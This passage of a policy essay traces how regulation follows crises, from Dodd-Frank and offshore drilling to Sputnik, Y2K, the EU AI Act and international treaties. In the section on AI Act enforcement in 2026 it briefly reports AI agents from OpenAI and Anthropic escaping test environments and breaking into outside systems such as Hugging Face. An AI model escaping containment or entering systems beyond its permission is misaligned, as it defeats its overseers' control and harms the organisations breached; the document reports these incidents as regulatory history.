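The two theories lead to opposite judgements of sunset clauses. Under such a clause, a law lapses unless Congress renews it, so its opponents need only block a vote. On Coffee's account, they could do this just when the public had stopped paying attention. Romano thinks public hearings would bring the press back and make it harder for any one lobby to control the result than it would be in an agency. Congress could instead schedule a review but leave the law in force unless it voted for a change. The law would then not lapse through neglect, but members would have less reason to take the review seriously.

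### The Dodd-Frank Act after 2010

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes how regulation weakened during the Act's first eight years, the downward half of his curve. Congress had told regulators to curb bonuses that rewarded bankers for taking dangerous risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and drafted tougher ones in 2016, but adopted neither. The Volcker Rule, the part of the Act that barred banks from trading securities for their own profit, did not take effect until 2015, and by 2018 regulators were proposing to loosen it. Coffee concedes that such trading did not cause the 2008 crash, which supports Romano's complaint about borrowed solutions.

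In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the size at which a bank automatically came under the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low, but he pointed out that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before 2008, would have fallen between the old and new thresholds. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed after a run by its depositors. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that lighter supervision after the 2018 law had contributed to the failure.

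The laws that followed the crash of 1929 stayed largely intact for half a century. Coffee suggests that the public understood those laws better and that the crash had more obvious villains. He also notes that Europe was slower to adopt reforms after 2008 but had not reversed them. Unlike in Washington, no single party can take control of the European Union in one election.

The consumer finance bureau, which the Act created from a plan older than the 2008 panic, shows how much an election can affect a regulator. The bureau has been largely inoperable since President Trump returned to office in 2025, and much of its work since then has reversed what it did before, according to Sweet (2026) in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent*. It dropped 17 of the 34 enforcement actions under way in January 2025 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *GAO issues initial report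 addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts*, 2026).

Congress had the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that legislators could not withhold its funding each year. In July 2025 a new law lowered the ceiling on those transfers. For that fiscal year, the ceiling fell from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The administration also tried to stop the funding altogether, but a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that this was unlawful and unconstitutional. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that two other judges had already reached similar decisions.

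Courts have also stopped the administration from dismissing most of the staff. It first tried to cut up to 90% of them, then about two-thirds, but an appeals court blocked the smaller cut in June 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to suspend layoffs until the Senate confirmed a director. The post had been vacant since January 2025. In September a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to back Brian Johnson, a bank executive and former deputy director of the bureau (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, was still urging senators to support him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

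The sine curve fits the timing of the bureau's decline better than it explains the cause. Its mechanism, quiet lobbying after the public loses interest, explains the abandoned bonus rules well, but at the bureau, officials who openly wanted to abolish the agency took charge of it. The courts have preserved the bureau's legal powers for a later government but have not made it bring cases.

### What "Policy Shock" found

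*Policy Shock* covers offshore oil and nuclear power as well as finance, using ten historical case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Its editors asked how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They found no standard response, and suggest that different kinds of crisis lead to different kinds of change. Balleisen and colleagues also describe exceptions to the idea that crises drive regulation. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, while Congress created a programme to reduce acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

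The editors deliberately chose cases in which some change had usually followed a crisis, so the book is stronger evidence about the forms that crisis regulation takes than about whether it works better than regulation made in calmer years. The acid rain programme, which cut power-station pollution for less than most forecasts predicted, suggests that legislators can write a good law without a disaster to prompt them.

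### Offshore drilling in the United States and Norway

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, according to Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues' *Introduction* (2017). The Minerals Management Service was responsible for offshore safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their income. Within a month the interior secretary announced he would separate these jobs. In June he renamed the agency, and by October 2011 three different offices handled revenue, leasing and safety.

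It is doubtful that the split dealt with the cause. Christopher Carrigan, a contributor to *Policy Shock*, has argued that the agency's safety staff and revenue collectors already worked largely apart, and that the agency was lenient because presidents and Congress wanted more drilling.

New rules probably mattered more than new offices. In October 2010 regulators required oil companies to run a full safety management system, expanding a proposal from the year before. They did not tighten standards for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, until 2016, and the next administration loosened some of those standards in 2019. Congress did not write the new offshore safety regime into law. The House passed a bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it.

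Norway's worst offshore accident happened in March 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, lost a leg in a storm and capsized. Of the 212 people aboard, 123 died. At the time, several agencies shared responsibility for safety at sea, and the maritime authorities oversaw floating rigs. In 1985 the government put the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate in charge of safety on both fixed and floating installations.

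Most Norwegian rules set the result a company must achieve and leave the company to show how it will achieve it. Regulators audit the company's management as well as its equipment, and unions and employers help develop the rules. Before 2010, American inspectors mainly checked equipment against a list, so a company could pass while managing its wells badly.

This approach predates the Kielland accident. Norway had passed a strong law on working conditions in 1977, and the Directorate issued guidelines on companies' own safety controls in 1979. The Directorate also handled both safety and oil resource management until 2004, although its safety staff answered to a different ministry from its resource staff. The Norwegian case therefore supports Carrigan's doubts that combined duties caused the American failure.

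No accident on a Norwegian platform since 1980 has killed nearly as many people as that year's disaster, but this is weak evidence that the rules work. In 2004 gas escaped beneath the Snorre A platform with more than 200 people aboard, and only luck and a quick response prevented a disaster. American waters also went about forty years without a very large blowout before the one in 2010. Norway has strong unions, a largely state-owned main oil company and far fewer platforms to watch than the United States, so its rules might not produce the same results elsewhere.

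### What improves a post-crisis regulator

An independent investigation helps most if it comes before the new rules. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, the British government waited for a judge, Lord Cullen, to report in 1990 and then accepted all 106 of his recommendations, including moving offshore safety out of the energy department. In the United States, the official commission on the 2008 financial crisis reported six months after Dodd-Frank became law, and its members disagreed along party lines about what had happened.

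Waiting for an investigation can also waste the opportunity for reform. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon reported in January 2011, after the House's bill had died in the Senate. *Policy Shock* proposes standing investigative agencies that, like the NTSB, could start work at once. The evidence for investigating first comes mostly from individual cases, and the British government had the advantage of being able to make most of Cullen's changes without a new statute.

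Existing expertise makes the response faster. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tighten its own rules. The American offshore regulator had its safety management rule ready within six months of the Deepwater Horizon blowout because staff had already drafted part of it. It is less certain that expertise also makes the response better. The Minerals Management Service fell short even though it employed engineers, as did the Basel accords even though experts spent years negotiating them.

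Scheduled review has the longest record, but its results are modest. In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws requiring periodic reviews of their agencies. Romano reports that the reviews improved some agencies and closed others, though no major ones, and that many states lost enthusiasm because the reviews took time and money. She acknowledges that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. Congress also attached expiry dates to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which it passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, but it made 14 of those powers permanent in 2006.

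## New institutions after shocks that killed no one, from Sputnik to ChatGPT

Governments can also act quickly when nobody has died. After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, the United States had a new defence research agency within about four months and a law creating a civilian space agency within ten, though neither agency was a regulator. Congress took longer to respond to the Farmington mine explosion. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports that Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, made a similar point when he told a conference that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation.

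### Sputnik, ARPA and NASA

Sputnik was a metal ball about two feet across that circled the Earth sending out a radio signal. Van Atta (2008), in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, thinks little of it as a technical achievement but calls its psychological and political impact massive. The United States and the Soviet Union were both known to be working on satellites for an international research year, yet many Americans had never imagined that the Soviets would be first, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead.

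President Eisenhower began with steps that needed no new law, such as appointing James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser in November. NASA's history of its own origins recounts that Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on 25 November and called 73 witnesses, which kept the subject in the news for weeks. On 6 December an American rocket carrying a small test satellite rose about a yard, fell back and exploded.

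On 7 February 1958 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, signed a departmental directive creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists its first fields as space technology, missile defence and solid rocket propellants. ARPA took over federal space projects, but only until the president could set up a civilian body, according to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*.

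Killian had told Eisenhower in December that many scientists strongly opposed military control of space research. In February a member of a White House panel set out four options. A wholly new agency would take too long to create. The Atomic Energy Commission had supporters in Congress but no experience of space. ARPA could start with little extra legislation, but military secrecy would hamper scientific work with other countries. That left the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had done research on flight for more than forty years.

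Eisenhower chose the NACA on 5 March, and officials drafted a bill in three weeks, according to NASA. Both chambers of Congress passed versions in June. They disagreed mainly over a policy board. The Senate wanted a strong one, but Eisenhower thought it would usurp his authority. Johnson settled the dispute by suggesting that the president chair the board. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October with 8,240 staff and a budget of about $340 million.

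About 97% of those staff came from the NACA, along with five research and test sites. The rest came from other space programmes. In 1960 the Army transferred its rocket engineers in Alabama to NASA, and by the end of that year they made up a third of its workforce. As with the FAA and the EPA, the government could move quickly because it was reorganising people it already employed. Without the NACA's laboratories, NASA would have had very little to open in October, three months after the law passed.

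Education and research also received more money. A Senate committee clerk suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances of passing, and its sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* authorised 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years. Funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, tripled, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*.

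None of this restrained anyone. Congress did not set up a licensing system for private space launches until 1984, although few companies had wanted to launch anything before then. Americans were afraid of Soviet rockets, which no American inspector could visit, so the obvious remedy was to build better rockets rather than restrict their own. Eisenhower was reluctant to race for prestige. According to the minutes of a February 1958 meeting, he preferred a good missile to a Moon shot because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".

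### Exposures in print

A book or magazine article can supply the shock when a harm is old but hidden. The food laws of 1906 are the best-documented case. Bills for a national food law had been before Congress since about 1880, and the Senate passed one in 1892. That bill was partly aimed at lard diluted with cottonseed oil, and the oil's producers had it stopped in the House. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes similar fights among baking powder makers and among distillers, in which each side wanted wording that would hurt the other.

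In autumn 1905, *Collier's* magazine published articles on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described how Chicago meat packers rubbed sour meat with soda to remove the smell. There was little evidence that processed food was poisoning people on a large scale, so the scandal was mostly about fraud and filth. In Law and Libecap's data, 32% of senators voted to take up a food and drug bill in March 1903, and 71% voted to pass a similar one in February 1906. The two votes were on different questions, so the gap only roughly measures the change in opinion.

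*The Jungle* gets too much credit for the food and drug law. It ran as a serial in a widely read socialist newspaper in 1905 but wasn't published as a book until late February 1906, around the time of the Senate vote. The *Collier's* articles probably did more to get the law passed. The novel led directly to the Meat Inspection Act, which greatly expanded federal inspection of slaughterhouses and canneries. Both laws passed that June and gave officials binding powers.

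Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965, and a federal vehicle safety law followed nine months later. The law let federal officials set safety standards for every new car and make manufacturers tell owners about defects. Officials could model the new standards on those that a 1964 law had set for cars the government bought.

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had a slower effect. In 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers supported much of what Carson had written about pesticides, and in 1964 Congress made it easier for officials to take dangerous ones off the market. DDT, the most famous pesticide, remained in use until 1972, ten years after the book, when the new EPA banned it for nearly all purposes.

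The harms these publications described were already happening, and cars were killing almost 50,000 Americans a year. The laws that followed were therefore crisis-driven, even though publications drew attention to the harms. A harder test is whether governments will act on a danger that has not yet hurt many people.

### A comet and a deadline

In July 1994 more than twenty fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the dates, so people could watch. That week a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a ten-year search for large asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. The plan already existed in outline. Congress had commissioned a study in 1990, after an asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth, and astronomers had proposed a network of search telescopes in 1992.

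NASA committed to the search only in 1998, four years after the impacts, when it set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal around 2011. In 2005 Congress added a target for asteroids at least 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half of them by that date. NASA also opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. These measures are all on the study rung of the ladder of powers, which is hardly a failing here because asteroids have no owners to license or fine.

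The Year 2000 problem began with a programming shortcut rather than an event. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60 instead of 40. Specialists had warned about this for years. The approaching date then put pressure on people to act, much as a disaster usually does, because everyone knew about it, nobody could postpone it, and managers who ignored it could expect to be blamed personally for a public failure.

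In February 1998, 23 months before the year 2000 computer deadline, President Clinton created a council by executive order to coordinate federal agencies and encourage companies to prepare. It had a small staff and no power over private firms, and it closed in 2000. To encourage companies to share information, Congress limited their liability for what they disclosed about their readiness. Existing regulators compelled companies to act. Bank supervisors, for example, examined banks' preparations and ordered some that had fallen behind to catch up. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on repairs.

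Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers, and that latecomers could use software that suppliers had already repaired for others. The danger was real in places. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, missed a date fault that miscalculated mothers' ages, and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

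The comparison with late starters is good evidence that, for many minor systems, waiting for failures and then repairing them would have been cheaper. It is much weaker evidence about banks and power companies, because a failure there could have spread before anyone fixed it, and few of these organisations in rich countries had done nothing to prepare.

### ChatGPT and the safety institutes

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Option Space calls the release a policy window because its rapid adoption (100 million users in two months) suddenly made officials and the public notice what AI could do. Researchers signed open letters about the risks, and several governments started work on new bodies.

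In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. Ministers wanted it to build up British capability as well as promote safety, much as Washington had sought to build up American capability after Sputnik. That November they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Britain also hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration.

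The British institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Its founding paper said the institute was not a regulator. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, but it could test a model before release only if the developer agreed.

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, and it too relied on voluntary agreements with companies. President Biden had gone slightly further in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

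Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. Ministers and officials could rename the institutes without a legislature's approval because no legislature had created them.

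The British institute continued its technical work under the new name. At the conference Bracy describes, Andrew Strait, one of the institute's officials, said that some AI systems could now carry out cyberattacks with very little human input, at least in simulations that may lack some real-world defences.

### The EU AI Act

When ChatGPT appeared, the European Union was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, had proposed in April 2021. The proposal would have regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for a program that ranked job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. A model that could do either task, and many others, did not fit this scheme well.

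National governments had begun to deal with this gap before ChatGPT. On 6 December 2022, six days after its release, their ministers adopted a position on the Act that covered general-purpose AI, using text officials had written earlier. The subject came up without ChatGPT, but its release probably explains much of how far the rules went. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties directly on the makers of large models. France, Germany and Italy tried that November to replace these duties with codes of conduct, but negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached in December.

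Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of human control and help with biological weapons. The Act became law on 1 August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release and more than three years after the proposal.

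The Commission set up its AI Office by its own decision in early 2024, and the office enforces the rules on models. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

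In September 2026 a spokesman for the European Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission thus has some of the strongest regulatory powers without having a licensing system. According to the Commission, developers must notify it when they build one of the most advanced models, but they do not need permission to release one.

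The AI Office's staff is small for such powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the office's employees worked on AI safety. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

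### Enforcement and delay by December 2026

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Days earlier, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing was a coincidence, since legislators had set the date two years earlier. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

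The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, one of whose models had also entered outside organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In its requests, the office asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

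Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing, so it may not cover a model that escapes before its developer releases it. If they are right, the AI Office cannot use its strongest powers at the stage when these agents escaped. The Commission evidently takes a broader view, since it asked about test environments, but no court has ruled on the question.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted more detail from both companies in November, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. Campaign groups and researchers urged it to go on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check.

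The older part of the Act is behind schedule. Its rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how legislators rushed the change through before the original deadline. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for many systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and from August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate.

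The amending law was partly a retreat, but Mondaq reports that it also let the AI Office carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. National enforcement looks weaker. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

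### Why money usually comes before restraint

| Shock | Body or law | Time taken | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug exposures, 1905–06 | Two federal laws, 1906 | Under a year | Inspection, seizure, prosecution |
| Sputnik, 1957 | ARPA, by directive | 4 months | Funding research |
| Sputnik, 1957 | NASA, by statute | 10 months | Research and spaceflight |
| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | Ban on most uses of DDT, 1972 | 10 years | Prohibition |
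| *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 1965 | Vehicle safety law, 1966 | 9 months | Safety standards |
| Shoemaker-Levy 9, 1994 | NASA's asteroid search goal, 1998 | 4 years | Observation |
| Year 2000 deadline | President's council, 1998 | 23 months before the date | Coordination |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | British and American institutes, 2023 | 11 months | Voluntary testing |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | EU rules on general-purpose models | 20 months to become law, 44 to enforcement | Information, testing, orders, fines |

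Research bodies and coordinators can start quickly because they require little of anyone outside government. ARPA needed one signature, and the two AI institutes needed no statute. A company that dislikes a testing institute can decline to cooperate, so it has little reason to fight the institute's creation. The asteroid search shows that even research can be delayed for years if no rival or deadline makes it urgent.

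Legislators granted binding powers within a year of the shock only in 1906 and 1966. In both cases people were already being cheated or killed, and legislators had earlier bills or standards to build on. Binding powers took longer when a shock only pointed to a future danger. Britain's fertility regulator began licensing clinics 13 years after Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978.

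The EU's rules on general-purpose models became law unusually fast for a danger that was still mostly predicted. The best explanation is that legislators could add them to a bill proposed in 2021, which already had committees, negotiators and a timetable, much as Congress added the new-drug clause to the food and drug bill in 1938. It probably also helped that Europe had few large AI developers to protect and that the EU had recent experience of writing strict technology laws. But France and Germany both had promising AI companies and fought the rules, and without a bill already close to completion they would have had much more time to do so.

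The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT came out, and the proposal took 39 months to become law. If the Commission had proposed it on the day of ChatGPT's release and the process had moved at the same pace, the law would have arrived in roughly early 2026 and enforcement in roughly 2028. The bill would still have been under negotiation in 2025, when, as Bracy recounts, governments were turning against AI regulation and the EU itself was preparing to loosen the Act.

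## International regimes for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed

The European Union adopted its rules on general-purpose AI through institutions that can bind 27 governments at once. No institution has that authority over Antarctica, outer space or the deep seabed, where a rule generally binds a state only if the state agrees to it. Governments nonetheless made binding rules for all three before anyone had built a missile base in Antarctica, put a nuclear bomb into orbit or opened a mine on the deep seabed. These treaties are the strongest international evidence that states can limit themselves in advance, although the states may have given up only what they did not yet want. The seabed is the best test of that objection, because companies now want to mine it.

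### The Antarctic Treaty

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. They were Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom, and some of their claims overlapped (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). In 1952 Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, but each reserved the right to make its own.

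Julio Escudero, a Chilean law professor, had suggested suspending the dispute in 1948, but little came of it for a decade. Then twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, for which the superpowers were also preparing satellites, and found that they could share the continent. President Eisenhower invited the other eleven to negotiate in May 1958. Their diplomats held about sixty preparatory meetings in Washington and signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) on 1 December 1959. It came into force in June 1961.

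Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty let countries sign without settling who owned what. Countries keep their existing claims, and others may continue to reject them. Nothing done while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Chile builds a station on land that Britain also claims, it adds nothing to Chile's legal case. This rule removed one of the main reasons for racing to build stations.

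The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste south of 60 degrees south. Soldiers may still go there to support research. Under Article VII, each government with a vote at the treaty's meetings may appoint its own nationals as observers, who can enter any station at any time without the host's permission and inspect its equipment. *The Antarctic Treaty* also requires governments to give notice of their expeditions, stations and any military personnel they send. New Zealand inspected American stations in 1963, and American observers visited Soviet ones soon afterwards, at a time when Moscow refused inspections on its own territory.

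Member states hold the Antarctic Treaty's binding powers of inspection, and an observer who finds a violation can only report it. The treaty had no permanent staff until a small secretariat opened in Buenos Aires in 2004. Even so, membership had grown to 56 countries by 2023, and no member is known to have built a military base or tested a weapon in Antarctica. Argentina and Britain kept attending Antarctic meetings in 1982 while at war over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area.

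### From a mining regulator to a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty left out mining, since any rule about minerals would have reopened the question of who owned them. Interest in mining grew in the 1970s, when a research ship drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of gas and, soon afterwards, the price of oil quadrupled. In 1977 the treaty's voting members agreed to hold off from mining while they worked out rules, and in June 1988, after six years of formal negotiation, they adopted a minerals convention in Wellington.

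The 1988 Antarctic minerals convention would have created a regulator with licensing powers for an industry that did not exist. Companies could have looked for minerals after giving notice, but a commission of member states would have had to agree unanimously before anyone could explore an area in detail or mine it. A committee for that area would then have issued licences with conditions. The convention could not take effect without the countries that claimed territory in Antarctica. Australia, one of those countries, announced in May 1989 that it would not sign. France, another, took the same position that year, and the convention never entered into force.

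Two oil spills had happened between the Wellington meeting and Australia's announcement. On 28 January 1989 the Bahía Paraíso, an Argentine navy supply ship with tourists aboard, ran aground near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of fuel. The Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska eight weeks later. The spills gave opponents of mining recent pictures of oil in cold water, and the Bahía Paraíso showed how hard a clean-up would be so far from any port.

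Opposition to the convention also had other sources. Environmental groups had been campaigning for an Antarctic "world park" well before 1989, and Greenpeace had run its own base on the continent since 1987. In France, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau collected more than a million signatures. Nine days before Australia's announcement, five Green candidates won seats in the Tasmanian state election, and the federal government had to hold an election within a year. Some Australian ministers also disliked what the convention meant for their country's territorial claim and for its mining companies, which might have had to compete with subsidised mines in Antarctica.

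In October 1991 the treaty's members signed the Madrid Protocol, which came into force in 1998. Article 7 prohibits any mineral activity except scientific research. The Protocol's text is only weak evidence that the spills led to it. A mining ban would not have prevented the Bahía Paraíso from running aground, since the ship was carrying supplies and tourists. The provisions on ship pollution and emergency response are much more relevant to the accident. The spills probably helped Australia and France to change course when they did and made it harder for other governments to defend the 1988 text, but domestic politics was already pushing both countries that way.

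The change was also smaller than it looks. Under the 1988 convention, one objection would have kept an area closed to mining. Under the Protocol, the voting members can lift the mining ban at any time if they all agree. From 2048 any of them can call a conference to review it, but ending the ban would still require binding rules for mining and the consent of every state that had a vote in 1991. The United States accepted this in exchange for a clause that lets a country withdraw if an approved change does not take effect within three years. The Protocol replaced a planned licensing body with a prohibition, and the environmental committee it created can only advise.

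### Weapons in orbit and the Moon

Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the United Nations apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. The most alarming possibility was a nuclear weapon in orbit. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, launched the next day. In 1963 a treaty banned nuclear tests in space. That October the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union had said they did not intend to.

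The Outer Space Treaty turned that resolution into law. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft in June 1966. Governments began signing the agreed text on 27 January 1967, and more than 110 countries have since joined. Under Article IV, no state may place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on the Moon or otherwise station them in space. Article II bars any country from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as its territory.

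The weapons ban in Article IV has large gaps. A long-range missile passes through space without entering orbit, so the treaty allows it. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system designed to send a warhead most of the way round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit, and the American government decided that the tests were not a violation. The treaty also allows conventional weapons in orbit. China did not breach Article IV when it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007 and left thousands of pieces of debris.

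No agency enforces the treaty. States may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but nobody has a right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. The treaty comes closest to providing a regulator in Article VI, which makes each government responsible for its own companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. National agencies therefore license private launches, under laws that differ considerably between countries.

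States gave up little military advantage when they banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, because a bomb in orbit was less accurate than a missile in a silo, harder to maintain and within range of a given target only at certain times. Such a bomb may now be becoming more useful for destroying satellites. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for this purpose, which Russia denied. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

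The Moon Agreement of 1979 was more ambitious but won much less support. It calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system for exploiting them once exploitation is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. American space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against it because they feared that a body like the one then under negotiation for the seabed would discourage investment. A 2015 US law lets American companies own whatever they extract in space, and several other countries have passed similar laws.

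### A licensing authority for the seabed

The deep seabed became contested because of its polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A British research ship first found them in 1873, and in the 1960s engineers predicted that companies would soon collect them in bulk. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to everyone. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and governments wrote it into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they negotiated from 1973 to 1982.

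Part XI of the Convention created the International Seabed Authority. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of roughly equal value and leave one for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining arm, the Enterprise. It also had to offer the Enterprise its technology and accept output limits that protected countries mining the same metals on land. The Reagan administration refused to sign, and several other industrial countries also stayed out. Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 to license American companies to mine in international waters until a suitable treaty applied.

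By 1990 metal prices were low and nobody expected mining soon. Governments revised Part XI through the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which prevails wherever the two conflict. Its preamble refers to market-oriented approaches, and its annex to "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining". The Agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on output, and gave the major economies more control over decisions. Germany, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. The Authority's members elected Italy to its governing council in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

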